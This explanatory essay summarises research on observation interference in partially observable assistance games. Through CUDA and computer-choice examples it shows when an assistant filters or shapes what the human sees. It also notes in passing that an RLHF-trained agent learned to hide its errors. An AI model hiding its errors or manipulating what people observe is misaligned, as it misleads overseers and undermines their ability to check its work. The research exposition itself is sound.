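In most offices, the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't. For example, the clerk knows about the calls, and the agent knows what it did while she was away. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between a human and an AI assistant. Both players want to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and each may see only part of the situation.

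The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to reveal its errors. In one example, it installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and they earn nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and they earn half a point on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas the agent trained by RLHF in case 1 learned to hide its errors.

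An assistant with the same goals as the human may have reasons to withhold information. Suppose she is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, which gives her less information but leads her to a better choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to do this if it can communicate what it knows to her without limit.

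The assistant may also withhold information to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two computers, and the assistant later has to choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. If both computers are built for ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her preference about brand. The assistant can learn her stronger preference by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine.

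This happens because the human is acting naively, which Emmons and colleagues define as taking the action with the best immediate result even when the assistant would learn more from another. The clerk acts this way in her recordings, holding disputed invoices because that was her job and not to teach an observer. Emmons and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game did learn to share information, look for it and answer questions.

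A third reason to withhold information comes from human error. Suppose a person must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. If she follows the exponential choice model with β = 1, she earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This is because the model predicts that she will often choose wrongly when she learns from the manual that only 1 point is at stake. The gain from the summary is tiny and depends on this model of error, which may not describe how people read manuals.

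When communication is free and unlimited in both directions, the human can act naively and the assistant never needs to interfere with what she sees. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that real communication takes time and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

Their best strategies also assume that both players know the rules of the game, including which hidden facts are possible and how likely each one is. An agent trained only on the clerk's screen hasn't learned that suppliers can be in dispute, so it wouldn't know to ask her about it.
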